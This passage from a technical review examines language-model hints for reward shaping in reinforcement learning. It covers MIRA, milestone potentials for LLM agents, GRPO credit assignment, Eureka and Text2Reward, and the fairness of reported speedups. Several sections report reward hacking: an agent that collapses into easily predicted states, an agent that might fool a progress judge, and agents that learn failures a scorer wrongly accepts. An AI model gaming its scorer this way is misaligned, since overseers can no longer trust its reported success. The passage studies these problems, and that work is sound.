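U is high when the agent's action matches a step in a memory of subgoals and routes. The memory starts with a language model's suggestions and grows with the agent's own successful attempts. U is the product of the similarity of the actions, the overlap between the two subgoals, and the estimated reward of the stored route.

The abstract's results are preliminary and cover two small grid worlds. In FrozenLake, the agents learned faster than ordinary PPO, though PPO eventually caught up. In DoorKey, they succeeded 95.3% of the time on new layouts. LLM4Teach, in which a language model supervises the agent throughout training, succeeded 97.0% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant.

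Keeping U out of the reward isn't enough to preserve PPO's convergence guarantees, although Nourzad and Joe-Wong state that it is. Under the optimal policy, dropping the key has an advantage of −0.17 and opening the door has an advantage of 0. If a bad memory gives dropping the key a U of 0.3 and ξ stays at 1, the adjusted advantages are 0.13 and 0, and training pushes the agent to drop the key. U also doesn't become negligible by itself as the agent improves, because the advantages of the actions a good policy takes shrink towards zero.

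In the fuller paper, *MIRA*, Nourzad and Joe-Wong (2026) fix this by shrinking ξ to zero over training, so the final policy is optimized only for the task reward. They also prove that U keeps the policy changing when the advantages are near zero, though not necessarily in the right direction.

MIRA used about 30 queries per run on a DoorKey variant with distracting objects, while LLM4Teach used more than 500 to reach a similar final return. MIRA also outperformed the potential-based method of Bhambri and colleagues, which needed over 50 queries and learned faster at first but levelled off at a lower return. Because potential-based shaping doesn't change the optimal policy, that plateau must reflect slow learning or a flaw in the shaping.

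Bad advice had a mild effect late in training. When Nourzad and Joe-Wong switched to a model that had given a wrong suggestion and turned off the filter for low-confidence answers, learning slowed and the final return dropped slightly. Using a poor model from the beginning did more harm. Gemma 3 suggested checking the door after every pickup, and agents with that suggestion in memory wasted many steps.

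### Guarantees, bad hints and model calls

| Route | Guarantee | When a bad hint shows | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping with Φ | Any Φ keeps the optimal policy | When learning is slow, or when someone checks Φ before training | One exchange for PRM4RL, about 5,000 per million steps for VLM-PBRS |
| Starting at Φ | Same learning as shaping, for a table | As with shaping | One score per state, or one program |
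| Q-shaping | Best values for the data collected | Within about 10,000 steps of the hint | One program per task |
| LINVIT | Close to optimal if λ suits the model | As Q estimates outweigh the model's preferences | Action probabilities for every state visited |
| Advantage shaping (MIRA) | Learns the original task as ξ goes to zero | Before use if the model is unsure, otherwise when the agent finds a better route | About 30 per run |

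Wu presents early detection as the main practical advantage of Q-shaping, because judging a reward may take a whole training run. This advantage holds when agents start scoring early in training. In a sparse task, all twenty agents may still have a score of zero after 15,000 steps, which leaves the program no basis for discarding any of them. A potential can be checked against known states before any training.

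Only a shaping potential can safely stay in force throughout training. Initial values, Q-shaping and MIRA are safe to the extent that the hint's influence fades, and LINVIT needs a small penalty. This matters for the version of Wu's method in which a person comments on the agent's behaviour during training and a model turns the comments into values. If wrong advice keeps coming, experience never overwrites it.

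## Do these potentials help train language agents?

The agent can itself be a language model. It reads a goal and the latest observation as text, writes an action such as "open cabinet 1", and reads the result. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up, in which the state is all the text so far, the discount factor is commonly 1, and the reward normally comes only at the end.

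Most such agents train with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which has no value network. The agent attempts the same task several times, and every action in attempt i gets the same advantage:

advantage = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

If every attempt in a group fails, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from that group. *Tev* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) calculates that with eight attempts per group, this happens in 66% of groups when the agent succeeds 5% of the time, and in 92% when it succeeds 1% of the time.

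Exact potential-based shaping leaves all failed attempts at a task with the same return, so GRPO needs another way of crediting actions to learn from the differences between them. Most of the 2026 methods give up the guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy.

### A ladder of milestones

*World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a second, frozen language model to estimate how much of the task the agent has completed, based on its interaction history. A value function would instead predict how well the agent will do from that point on.

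The judge can either compare two histories of the same task and pick the one that has made more progress, or place one history on a ladder of milestones. To build the ladder, a model reads the task description and one successful expert run, then writes 4 to 10 intermediate milestones, each with a value between 0 and 1. For a task involving a cup, the ladder starts with seeing the cup (0.10), picking it up (0.25) and carrying it to the sink (0.40). The milestones describe states rather than steps of the expert's route, and the judge never sees the expert run. The potential Φ is the value of the highest milestone reached.

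Training uses only the ladder, which requires a successful run for every task. These runs are easy to get in a simulator with a built-in planner but much harder to get for tasks such as office work. Each update also requires judging where up to 3,840 histories belong on the ladder, because it covers 16 tasks with eight attempts per task and up to 30 actions per attempt.

### How often the judge is right

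Zhao and colleagues tested seven models in two text environments. ALFWorld consists of household tasks, and in ScienceWorld the agent carries out school science experiments. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Judge | Pairs, ALFWorld | Pairs, ScienceWorld | Milestones, ALFWorld | Milestones, ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 20 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 80 | 81 | 60 | 48 |
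| Qwen3-VL 30B | 90 | 98 | 88 | 85 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B (used in training) | 93 | 95 | 87 | 70 |
| Average of all seven | 91 | 94 | 77 | 72 |

The averages over both environments are 92.5% for pairs and 74.7% for milestones. The milestone average matters more here because the milestones produce the reward. On ScienceWorld, the judge used in training misplaced three in ten histories, and a smaller model from the same family did clearly better.

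The correct answers came from the environments. In ALFWorld, progress was the share of the expert planner's remaining steps that the agent had saved. The pairs test left out histories with similar progress, which made it easier. The milestone labels, by contrast, may understate the judge's accuracy. A history counts as having reached a milestone if its progress score is as high as the expert's was at that point, even if the agent did different things to get there, so some of the judge's "mistakes" may be correct readings of the milestone's text.

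### What ρ does to the guarantee

The reward for each action is the task reward plus γΦ(x′) − Φ(x), where x and x′ are the histories before and after the action and γ = 0.99. This is the exact form of potential-based shaping. But when Zhao and colleagues add up the later rewards to credit an action, they discount them by γρ = 0.9405 per step, with ρ = 0.95.

Take the history that the agent reaches k steps after the action. Its potential enters the sum twice, on arrival with weight γ(γρ)ᵏ⁻¹ and on departure with weight −(γρ)ᵏ. Together these make

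γ(γρ)ᵏ⁻¹ − (γρ)ᵏ = γ(1 − ρ)(γρ)ᵏ⁻¹

which is zero only if ρ = 1. The same result follows from splitting the shaping reward in two:

γΦ(x′) − Φ(x) = [γρΦ(x′) − Φ(x)] + γ(1 − ρ)Φ(x′)

The bracketed term is exact shaping for a task with discount factor γρ. The remaining term is a direct reward of 0.0495Φ(x′) on every step, much like the one implicit in the robot estimators' plain differences.

Zhao and colleagues intend the return to favour an agent that makes progress early and keeps it, and they acknowledge that the method isn't policy-invariant. With ρ = 0.95, though, the preference is weak. In their three-step example, with γ = 1, losing all progress for one step and then regaining it lowers an agent's return by (1 − ρ)ρ, or 0.0475, while the reward for success is 10.

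A second departure has more effect. At the end of a failed attempt, they keep the last potential instead of setting it to zero, so ρ = 1 alone wouldn't restore the guarantee. Suppose the agent from the key task is holding the key, with Φ = 0.3, and has ten actions left. It either opens the door (0.6) or drops the key (0), stays in that situation until time runs out, and fails. With γ = 0.99, the two actions get this credit:

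| Setting | Opening the door | Dropping the key | Optimal policy preserved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 1, final potential 0 | −0.30 | −0.30 | Yes |
| ρ = 1, final potential kept | 0.24 | −0.30 | No |
| ρ = 0.95, final potential kept (as published) | 0.25 | −0.30 | No |
| ρ = 0, only the next step counts | 0.29 | −0.30 | No |
| γρ in the shaping term too, final potential 0 | −0.30 | −0.30 | Yes, for a task discounted by γρ |

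In the rows that preserve the optimal policy, both actions get the same credit, so the agent can't learn from a failed attempt that opening the door was the better choice. Nearly all of the signal in this example comes from the final potential, and changing ρ from 1 to 0.95 adds only 0.01.

*HarnessMDP* (2026) keeps the guarantee for a program that controls a language agent, but its experiments set the potential to zero everywhere, so they don't test shaping.

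The published setting could distort an agent's choices, but only slightly, because the reward for success is 10 and the potential never exceeds 1. Suppose the agent is at Φ = 0.9 with ten actions left, and can either wait or try a final step that ruins everything if it fails. Trying is better under the original reward however small the chance of success, but under the shaped return it is better only if that chance is above about 8%.

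### The training gains

The agents were three small Qwen models. The figures are success rates in percent on held-out tasks, which Zhao and colleagues report as averages over three runs.

| Agent | Environment | Untrained | GRPO, outcome only | With potentials | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | ALFWorld | 10.93 | 53.90 | 60.50 | 6.60 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | ScienceWorld | 8.59 | 51.56 | 55.39 | 3.83 |
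| Qwen2.5 7B | ALFWorld | 15.62 | 68.70 | 72.10 | 3.40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ScienceWorld | 13.28 | 66.40 | 74.73 | 8.33 |
| Qwen3 4B | ALFWorld | 22.65 | 48.43 | 53.64 | 5.21 |
| Qwen3 4B | ScienceWorld | 19.53 | 42.96 | 46.09 | 3.13 |

The average gain is 5.08 points. All six gains are positive, which would happen by chance one time in 64 if the potentials did nothing, but the individual gains are uncertain. The paper doesn't report how much results varied between runs. It reports evaluating ALFWorld on all 134 held-out games, but all six untrained success rates are exact multiples of 1/128, which suggests that each test covered 128 episodes. If so, a gain of 3.13 points is four extra successes per test.

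The bigger problem is that the comparison changes two things at once. The GRPO agents get one advantage per attempt, while the agents with potentials get a separate one for every action. Crediting actions separately can help a great deal with no judge at all. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PGPO*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on ALFWorld and tested it on unseen tasks:

- Plain GRPO reached 70.1%.
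- Comparing the actions that different attempts took after the same observation, using only the final outcomes, reached 83.7%.
- Adding a potential to that comparison reached 88.7%.

Zheng and colleagues set the potential of an observation to the average return of the attempts in the group that passed through it, so an action in a failed attempt gets credit if it led somewhere from which other attempts succeeded. They don't claim policy invariance either. HGPO, a rival method without the potential, did slightly better on these tasks, with a success rate of 90.2%. The training set-ups differ from those of Zhao and colleagues, so the success rates aren't directly comparable, but an agent with less than a quarter of the parameters of their 7B agent did much better. Nobody has tested per-action credit with and without the judge, so it's unclear how much of the 5 points comes from the judge's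 knowledge.

### When every attempt fails

Dividing by the group's standard deviation has a side effect. In a group where every attempt fails, the returns differ only through the shaping, say λsᵢ for attempt i, where λ is the weight of the shaping reward. The advantage is then

(λsᵢ − λs̄) / (λσ) = (sᵢ − s̄) / σ

where s̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the sᵢ. The weight λ has disappeared, so a tiny hint pushes the agent as hard as a real success would. The 10-to-1 ratio that limited the distortion above is no protection here, because nobody in the group has earned the 10. Such groups are common early on. An untrained agent that succeeds on 10.9% of its attempts fails all eight about 40% of the time, and more often if some tasks are harder than others.

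*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows that such a reward can make training collapse. The agent had to predict its next observation, a rule scored the prediction from 0 to 1, and the agent received 0.1 times the change in that score as an extra reward. This extra reward can't exceed 0.1 over a whole episode. All eleven runs that kept it and the usual division by the standard deviation collapsed. On ALFWorld, prediction accuracy rose to 100% and success fell to zero, because the agent settled into situations where it could predict everything. Cutting the weight to 0.03 or 0.01 made no difference. Removing only the division brought the agent back to the baseline's performance, but not above it.

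Zhao and colleagues use the same division, over all the steps in a group, and their agents didn't collapse. This is probably because their potential measures progress on the task. An agent can raise its own prediction score by doing nothing interesting, but it has to pick up the cup to reach the next milestone, unless it can fool the judge. Extra reward at each step doesn't reliably help, even when it is about the task. Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, found that naively designed rewards for each turn lowered a customer-service agent's performance by up to 14 percentage points.

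### Progress measured by code

Hu and colleagues compute Φ with programs that coding agents wrote once, and no model takes part in the scoring. They generate each long terminal task, such as repairing a corrupted sales database, from a hidden correct version, so a program can compare the agent's files with the right answer after every turn. Φ is a weighted sum over the parts of the task, and no part can score higher than the parts it depends on, so an aggregate table built on wrong data earns nothing.

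The return is 1 for passing plus 0.25 times the final Φ. Hu and colleagues keep the final potential because setting it to zero would give all failed attempts the same return again. They also show that a policy that sometimes passes can average less than one that never does, even though a passing attempt always has a higher return than a failing one. For example, a policy that passes 10% of the time and otherwise ends with Φ at 0 averages 0.125, while one that always stops just short of finishing averages almost 0.25. This reversal is possible only when the success rates differ by less than 20 points, which is a large margin on tasks that untrained open models pass about 3% of the time.

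They compared reward designs on a 9-billion-parameter model, using 18 tasks from a separate benchmark and five attempts at each:

| Reward | Average score | Tasks solved at least once | GPU-hours per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail only | 0.25 | 1 of 18 | 16.7 |
| Φ itself at every turn, plus pass or fail | 0.29 | 1 of 18 | 9.7 |
| Change in Φ, plus pass or fail | 0.29 | 2 of 18 | 9.0 |

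The number of solved tasks differs by only one. The saving in computing is better evidence, because the pass-or-fail version has to discard and replace every group in which all attempts fail. With Φ itself as the reward, more attempts reached the text limit before the agent submitted its work, which resembles the behavior of the agent that waits in the doorway.

### Scoring the chain of thought

Reasoning models write a long trace before they answer, and here too a checker usually rewards only the final answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, add a score for the trace. DeepSeek-V3.2 compared pairs of traces that had both reached the right answer, judging whether they were well organized, concise and sound, and an 8-billion-parameter scorer learned from 103,000 of these comparisons. The reward is zero for a wrong answer and

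0.8 + 0.2 × σ(score)

for a right one, where σ is the sigmoid function. Averaged over five general and five mathematical benchmarks, three models trained this way scored 2.0 to 3.9 points higher than with the checker alone.

The paper also states a theorem that this reward preserves the set of optimal policies, but the theorem is false. The proof defines the potential of a half-written trace as its score if the final answer will be right, and zero otherwise. That isn't a function of the state, since the same half-written trace can end in a right or a wrong answer. The proof also doesn't set the final potential to zero, so the sum over the trace telescopes to the score of the finished trace, which is the bonus itself. Setting the final potential to zero would make the bonus vanish.

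Two models that always answer correctly get the same reward from the checker. If σ(score) is 0.9 for one and 0.5 for the other, their new rewards are 0.98 and 0.90, so only the first can be optimal. This is harmless and presumably intended. But when models make mistakes, style can outweigh accuracy. A model that is right 85% of the time with σ(score) = 0.1 averages 0.70, while one that is right 75% of the time with σ(score) = 0.9 averages 0.74.

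One half of the theorem still holds. Every correct trace earns at least 0.8 and every wrong one earns nothing, so a model that could write any trace would maximize its reward by always answering correctly. A less accurate model can earn a higher average reward than a more accurate one only if its accuracy is more than 80% of the other's, and in the published runs accuracy went up. The bonus lets GRPO learn from groups where every answer is right, but not from groups where every answer is wrong.

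## Do the reported speedups survive fair comparison?

A speedup is measured by comparing two sets of training runs, and researchers usually choose, tune and run both themselves. Zhao and colleagues' gains for language agents may come partly from crediting each action separately, which shows how a baseline can make a method look better than it is. Researchers have scrutinized this problem most for direct rewards, where a language model writes the whole reward function. Text2Reward and Eureka, two 2023 systems, established that approach, and PRM4RL and Q-shaping each use one or both as baselines.

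### How the two systems write reward code

Text2Reward (Xie and colleagues) describes the environment to GPT-4 as a short set of Python classes. For a robot arm, these list the gripper's position, a test for whether it is holding something, and the position and speed of each object. The prompt also includes helper functions, a one-sentence instruction and, optionally, a worked example. GPT-4 returns a function that computes a reward at every step. Running this code and sending any error message back to GPT-4 cut the share of faulty functions from 10% to almost zero. After training, a person can watch a video of the agent and describe what went wrong, and GPT-4 rewrites the function. On a cube-stacking task, this feedback raised success from zero to nearly 100% when the prompt included an example.

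Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, replaced the person with a search:

1. GPT-4 reads the task description and the part of the simulator's source code that computes the agent's observations, then writes 16 reward functions.
2. A program trains one agent with each function and keeps the function whose agent scores highest on the task's own success measure.
3. GPT-4 receives that function, along with a table of how each term in it changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.
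4. The cycle runs five times.

In one example, a robot hand has to turn an object to one target orientation after another. In the table, the rotation term stayed flat at about 0.34, and GPT-4 added a penalty for spinning the object too fast. The penalty is backwards because it is largest just above the speed limit and almost vanishes at higher speeds. The score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43 consecutive successes. With one training run per function, the gain may have been luck.

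Neither system turns its code into a potential, so human feedback and search have to catch any mistake that would change the optimal policy.

### What Eureka's comparison with experts leaves out

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks. Nine came with the simulator Isaac Gym, such as balancing a pole or making a humanoid run, and the other 20 were the two-handed tasks of Bi-DexHands. The human baseline was the reward function that came with each task. The "sparse" baseline was the success measure itself, used as the reward. They report that Eureka outperformed human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52%, where

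normalized score = (method − sparse) / |human − sparse|

The 83% seems to include ties, since it corresponds to 24 of 29 tasks and the paper counts 24 on which Eureka did better than the human reward or about as well. The average is also sensitive to tasks where the human reward barely beats the sparse one, because the score is divided by that small difference. One reward function for opening a cabinet scored 11.98. Ma and colleagues sensibly limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging, but the resulting average is hard to interpret.

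Some of the human rewards were also poor. On a task with a kettle and a bucket, agents trained on the expert's reward had a success rate of 11%. One round of Eureka's revisions to that reward raised the rate to 91%. However, the benchmarks' designers had tuned the PPO settings to suit the human rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage.

The largest omission from these comparisons is the simulation used to search for a reward. One search trains 80 agents, in 5 rounds of 16. Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task and reported the best, so each headline result required 400 training runs. Their learning curves show agents learning faster with Eureka's rewards, but the curves cover only the final training runs. For someone with one task to solve, the search would take far more simulation than the faster learning saves. Sarukkai and colleagues found that a single search needed 48 training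 runs on Bi-DexHands to match the human rewards.

A large search can succeed even if the model rarely writes a good function. If only 5% of functions work, a set of 80 has a 98% chance of containing at least one that works.

The search also uses the success measure, which contains information missing from the prompt. In Bi-DexHands, the official description of the task DoorCloseInward is about opening a closed door, but the success measure requires the door to be closed. An agent trained on a reward that followed the description literally would score zero, so the search would discard that reward. Ma and colleagues trained five new agents on each winning function, which guards against a lucky training run but doesn't remove the advantage of choosing the function by the same measure they report.

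Access to source code can give away part of the answer too. For the running humanoid, the code in the prompt already computes a variable called "potentials", which is minus the distance to the target divided by the time step, and it also keeps the previous value. The difference between the two is the humanoid's speed towards the target, which is nearly the success measure. (The humanoid rewards printed in the paper use the robot's velocity instead, so GPT-4 didn't need this help.)

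Text2Reward involved much less search. On 13 of 17 robot-arm tasks, its agents did about as well as agents trained with the expert's reward, in both success rate and learning speed. Xie and colleagues tuned the training settings for the expert's reward, then kept them fixed, and ran five seeds per method. The result is good evidence that GPT-4 can stand in for the expert on these tasks. But the main learning curves compare Text2Reward with the expert reward and an earlier reward-writing system, not with the sparse reward, so the result doesn't show how much time either kind of reward saves.

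### Exploration bonuses as a baseline

A bonus for visiting unfamiliar states can also help an agent and needs no language model, but Ma and colleagues didn't compare Eureka with one. The closest test is the version of ProgressCounts that groups states by generic hashing. This version did much worse than the full method on average, but it came within three percentage points on six Bi-DexHands tasks that the full method solved more than 90% of the time. One of these was the bottle cap task, where Eureka did far worse than both. On those six tasks, the language model's knowledge seems to have added little.

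An exploration bonus can also make a misleadingly weak baseline if nobody tunes it. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* includes RND, which gives a bonus in states where a small network makes poor predictions. The researchers tried three weights for the bonus on two MiniGrid rooms where the agent must fetch a key and open a door:

| Weight of the RND bonus | Small room (DoorKey-5×5) | Larger room (DoorKey-8×8) |
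|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100.0% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 (used in the main comparison) | 14.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.5 | 4.5% | 0.4% |
| No bonus | 99.8% | 2.3% |

In the small room, the default weight spoiled the agent's performance on a task that an ordinary agent solves almost every time. In the larger room, no weight helped within the budget of 3,000 episodes. The budget matters here too. When Sarukkai and colleagues combined RND with a stronger exploration method, NovelD, agents reached their target on four mazes with locked doors after 5 to 17 million steps.

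### Could the model have remembered the answer?

Benchmark code and expert-written rewards are public, so a model may have seen them during training, a problem called contamination. If it has, the experiment measures how well the model remembers an existing solution, which would be of little use on a new task.

Ma and colleagues consider it unlikely that GPT-4 knew much about the tasks, because its knowledge ended in September 2021 and both benchmarks came out around then or later. This argument is reasonable for Bi-DexHands, which dates from 2022. It is weaker for Isaac Gym because, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, researchers had already used tasks like the running humanoid in other simulators for years.

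Eureka also checked whether its rewards resembled the human ones. On the nine Isaac tasks, it computed both rewards for every step that an agent took in training and measured their correlation. A copied reward would have a correlation near 1. Most correlations were weak, and a few were negative even though Eureka's reward worked better. For the task of turning an object in the hand, the correlation was −0.26 and the normalized score was 1.45. That reward's rotation term can give an object that is half a turn off the same value as one in exactly the right orientation, so it is hardly a polished solution recalled from memory.

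The correlations were higher on simpler and better-known tasks. Ma and colleagues suggest that human rewards are already close to optimal on easy tasks, which leaves less room for a different solution. But the same pattern would appear if the model had partly memorized the better-known tasks. The test also didn't cover Bi-DexHands.

The dates are only partial evidence against memorization in Text2Reward, which used the same version of GPT-4. ManiSkill2 came out in 2023, after the model's training cutoff, but Meta-World came out before it. Text2Reward also removed each task's own expert code from the pool of worked examples. When given no examples, GPT-4 wrote a reward for lifting a cube that was a weighted sum of distances and looked nothing like the expert's code, so GPT-4 probably wasn't reproducing that code from memory.

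The worked examples also supply expert knowledge. With an example in the prompt, GPT-4's reward for moving a cube to a goal gives 2.25 for success, 0.25 for a grasp and 1 − tanh(5 × distance) for approaching the cube. All three appear in the expert's code for lifting a cube, another task in the same set. GPT-4's reward for lifting a cube likewise uses the values 5 and 1 from the expert's code for moving a cube. In each case, the example was evidently the expert's solution to the other task. This is a legitimate way to use a library of rewards, but the results with examples partly measure how well GPT-4 adapts an expert's code.

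Both teams also tried tasks with no published reward. Ma and colleagues trained a simulated hand to spin a pen. The agent first learned to turn the pen to random orientations and then practised the spinning sequence, with the same Eureka reward throughout. It could then spin the pen many times in a row, while agents that skipped either stage couldn't complete one spin. Xie and colleagues trained two simulated robots on six movements, including a back flip and lying down. The researchers judged success from videos, and the success rates were 94% to 100%.

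These tests show that the models can do more than copy. However, the robots, simulators and variable names were all familiar, and the pen task is a standard object-turning task with a pen in place of a cube. A cleaner test, which neither team reports, would rename a known benchmark's variables, renumber its actions or change a rule, and compare the results with those on the original.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* says it can't determine whether its models had seen MiniGrid. Claude Haiku 4.5 may not have remembered it well, since its code sometimes got MiniGrid's action numbers wrong when the prompt was short. For example, it treated them as compass directions, when 0 and 1 are turns. A full description of the interface removed these errors.

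The argument that a benchmark is too new to be in a model's training data gets weaker with each new model. Sarukkai and colleagues tested on Bi-DexHands with a version of GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024, two years after the benchmark came out and six months after the Eureka paper, which included a promise to release its generated rewards.

### A reward-writing study with more controls

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* is the most careful of these comparisons. The researchers trained PPO agents on nine MiniGrid tasks and four simulated-robot tasks, mostly with ten runs per condition. In the one-shot condition, Haiku 4.5 wrote a reward function in a single call. In the refined condition, an agent first trained on the function for 500 episodes. If it succeeded less than 95% of the time, Haiku received the code, the results, a diagnosis of the failure and a list of common mistakes, and wrote a new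 version. This could happen up to three times before a new agent trained from scratch for 3,000 episodes.

The figures are success rates in percent over the last 100 episodes.

| Task | No shaping | One-shot code | Refined code | Human-written shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
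| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

Generated rewards helped most in tasks with a key and a door, where there are obvious intermediate steps to reward. On LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did best with no shaping. Even human-written shaping hurt in FourRooms, where the agent only has to find its way to the goal, with no intermediate steps like getting a key or opening a door.

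None of these rewards are potentials. The researchers note that they leave out the discount correction and aren't guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy, so the losses could come from slower learning or from a changed task. Testing a potential built from the same hints would have distinguished the two explanations. Almost nothing worked in the harder MiniGrid tasks. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, two simulated running robots, no generated reward was reliably better than the environment's own.

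### How much of the gain came from the prompt?

Compared with the one-shot condition, the refined condition had more calls to the model, more training episodes, and a prompt with better advice. The researchers tested each of these differences.

To separate the diagnosis from the general advice, they removed parts of the feedback that Haiku received between rounds:

| Feedback after each trial | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
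|---|---|---|
| Results only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Results and the list of common mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Results, the list and a specific diagnosis | 97.6% | 86.7% |

On KeyCorridor, the fixed list of mistakes accounts for most of the improvement. The further gains from the diagnosis, 10 and 16 percentage points, weren't statistically significant.

They then gave the one-shot condition the same advice and a complete description of the interface from the start, and repeated the comparison with three models. Each pair of runs began with the same function and random seed.

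| Model | DoorKey-8×8: one-shot | DoorKey-8×8: refined | KeyCorridor: one-shot | KeyCorridor: refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% | 94.6% | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1% | 99.9% | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% | 99.6% | 62.7% | 77.9% |

The better prompt raised Haiku's one-shot results by about 21 points on both tasks, so the original one-shot baseline was weak. Refinement still had the higher average in five of the six comparisons, but none of the differences was significant after correction for multiple testing.

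That correction doesn't show that refinement is useless. With Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, refinement improved four of the ten runs and left the other six unchanged. If refinement made no real difference, all four changes would go the same way one time in eight. Correcting for the six tests raises that p-value to 0.75, however large the four improvements were. Opus 5 already did so well without refinement that ten runs couldn't show whether refinement helped.

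### Training budget, selection and luck

Refinement can use up to 4,500 episodes, compared with 3,000 for the other conditions. With 4,500 episodes, unshaped agents still succeeded only 4.7% of the time on DoorKey-8×8 and 12.9% on KeyCorridor, so extra training doesn't explain the gain over no shaping. But the extra training raised the one-shot agents' success rate on KeyCorridor from 31.2% to 54.8%. On Hopper, 600 extra episodes raised the unshaped agents' return from 453 to 882, while agents with refined rewards reached at most 525.

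A simpler use of extra calls is to have the model write several functions and keep the best. The researchers tested this with three functions per run and got 92.3% on DoorKey-8×8 and 60.1% on KeyCorridor. One can almost predict these numbers from the one-shot results. Suppose that each function either works or fails completely, and that a short trial shows which. On DoorKey-8×8, one function works 58.3% of the time, so at least one of three works

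1 − (1 − 0.583)³ = 0.93

of the time. Four functions, which is as many as refinement can use, would give 97%, the same as refinement's 97.6%. On KeyCorridor, the formula gives 67% for three functions and 78% for four, so refinement's 86.7% there looks like a real advantage.

The advantage may not hold up, though. The researchers repeated the refined condition on KeyCorridor five times as a reference for other experiments, each time with fresh functions and three to five runs. The averages were 71%, 55%, 53%, 40% and 35%, or about 50% overall, well below the 87% in the main table. In another test, Haiku wrote two functions and then two revisions based only on the results, using the same number of calls and episodes as refinement. This scored higher than refinement on both tasks (98.4% against 94.6%, and 61.7% against 46.5%), though neither difference was significant.

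To find the source of the variation, the researchers trained five agents with different random seeds on each of five generated functions per task. The choice of function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variance on DoorKey-8×8 (95% interval 66% to 100%) and 50% on KeyCorridor (0% to 90%). The estimates were 19% on Reacher, an arm-reaching task, and 7% on Hopper, where randomness in training mattered more.

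Ma and colleagues evaluated each winning Eureka function with five training runs. Their error bars therefore capture variation between training runs but not variation in the functions GPT-4 writes, which accounts for nearly all of the uncertainty on a task like DoorKey-8×8. Running Eureka again could give quite different results.

### Searching without a success measure

*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) presents LEARN-Opt, which is unrelated to the earlier LEARN. Unlike Eureka, LEARN-Opt receives no source code or success measure, only a written description of the system to be controlled and the goal. A language model writes the reward functions, and a program trains agents on them. The model then writes its own measures of success from the recorded behaviour, ranks the functions and picks one.

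Cardenoso and Caarls report results comparable to or better than Eureka's. They also found that the average generated function fails, so a user has to run the whole process several times, which agrees with the variance on DoorKey-8×8. They report that cheap models can find functions as good as those of larger models, presumably because a weaker model also writes a good one given enough attempts. Because the same model writes both the reward and the test, a misunderstanding of the goal could affect both and go unnoticed.

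The amount of help each method gets matters as much as the number of attempts when researchers compare ways of getting a reward from a model. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2024) compares reward code with AI feedback, in which a model judges what the agent has done. The feedback came from PaliGemma, a small open model. The code-writing methods needed a leading closed model and either expert demonstrations or specialist knowledge to match the results from that feedback. A comparison that gave the code-writing methods this help without reporting it would make the two approaches look equal.

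### What a convincing test would include

None of the potential-based studies seems to include every control that these results call for, but several include some of them:

- **All the training steps count, including search.** PRM4RL is strong here because GPT-4o writes its potential in one exchange with no search. The comparisons for the reusable potentials of Zhang, Li and colleagues leave out the steps spent on making the recordings.
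- **The unshaped agent has the same settings and a fair chance.** The tests of VLM-PBRS fall short here because of the difference in memory size.
- **A tuned exploration bonus is among the baselines.** Zhang, Li and colleagues compared their potentials with four exploration methods. The main comparisons for PRM4RL and VLM-PBRS include none.
- **The same hint also serves as a direct reward.** This shows whether the potential form matters. Zhang, Gao and colleagues did it for PRM4RL, and Müller and Kudenko did it with the same kind of labels.
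- **The model produces the hint afresh several times.** In VLM-PBRS, every run collects its own labels, so differences between runs reflect the model's answers as well as luck in training. Gu and colleagues' test with subgoals from four models is a partial version of this. The potentials that GPT-4o wrote for PRM4RL need this test most, since one function can contain several mistakes.
- **Some tasks are new to the model.** The unseen tasks of Zhang, Li and colleagues were new to the recordings but not necessarily to the model, since MiniGrid and Crafter are public. A version with renamed objects and altered rules would be a better check, and inexpensive to make for a grid world.

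## How do agents exploit a model that scores them?

Comparisons of learning speed usually track how often an agent succeeds. The success rate can rise while the agent also learns a behaviour that fails the task but that the scorer rates as a success, which is called a false positive. False positives may be rare in recorded videos, but they can become more common during training because it shifts the agent's attempts towards whatever the scorer rates highly.

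### Why rare mistakes become common

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts at a task and succeeds in 10. The scorer accepts all 10 successes and, by mistake, 50 of the 990 failures, so 95% of its decisions are correct. Training then teaches the agent to repeat the 60 accepted attempts. The agent now succeeds 10 times in 60, or about 17% of the time.

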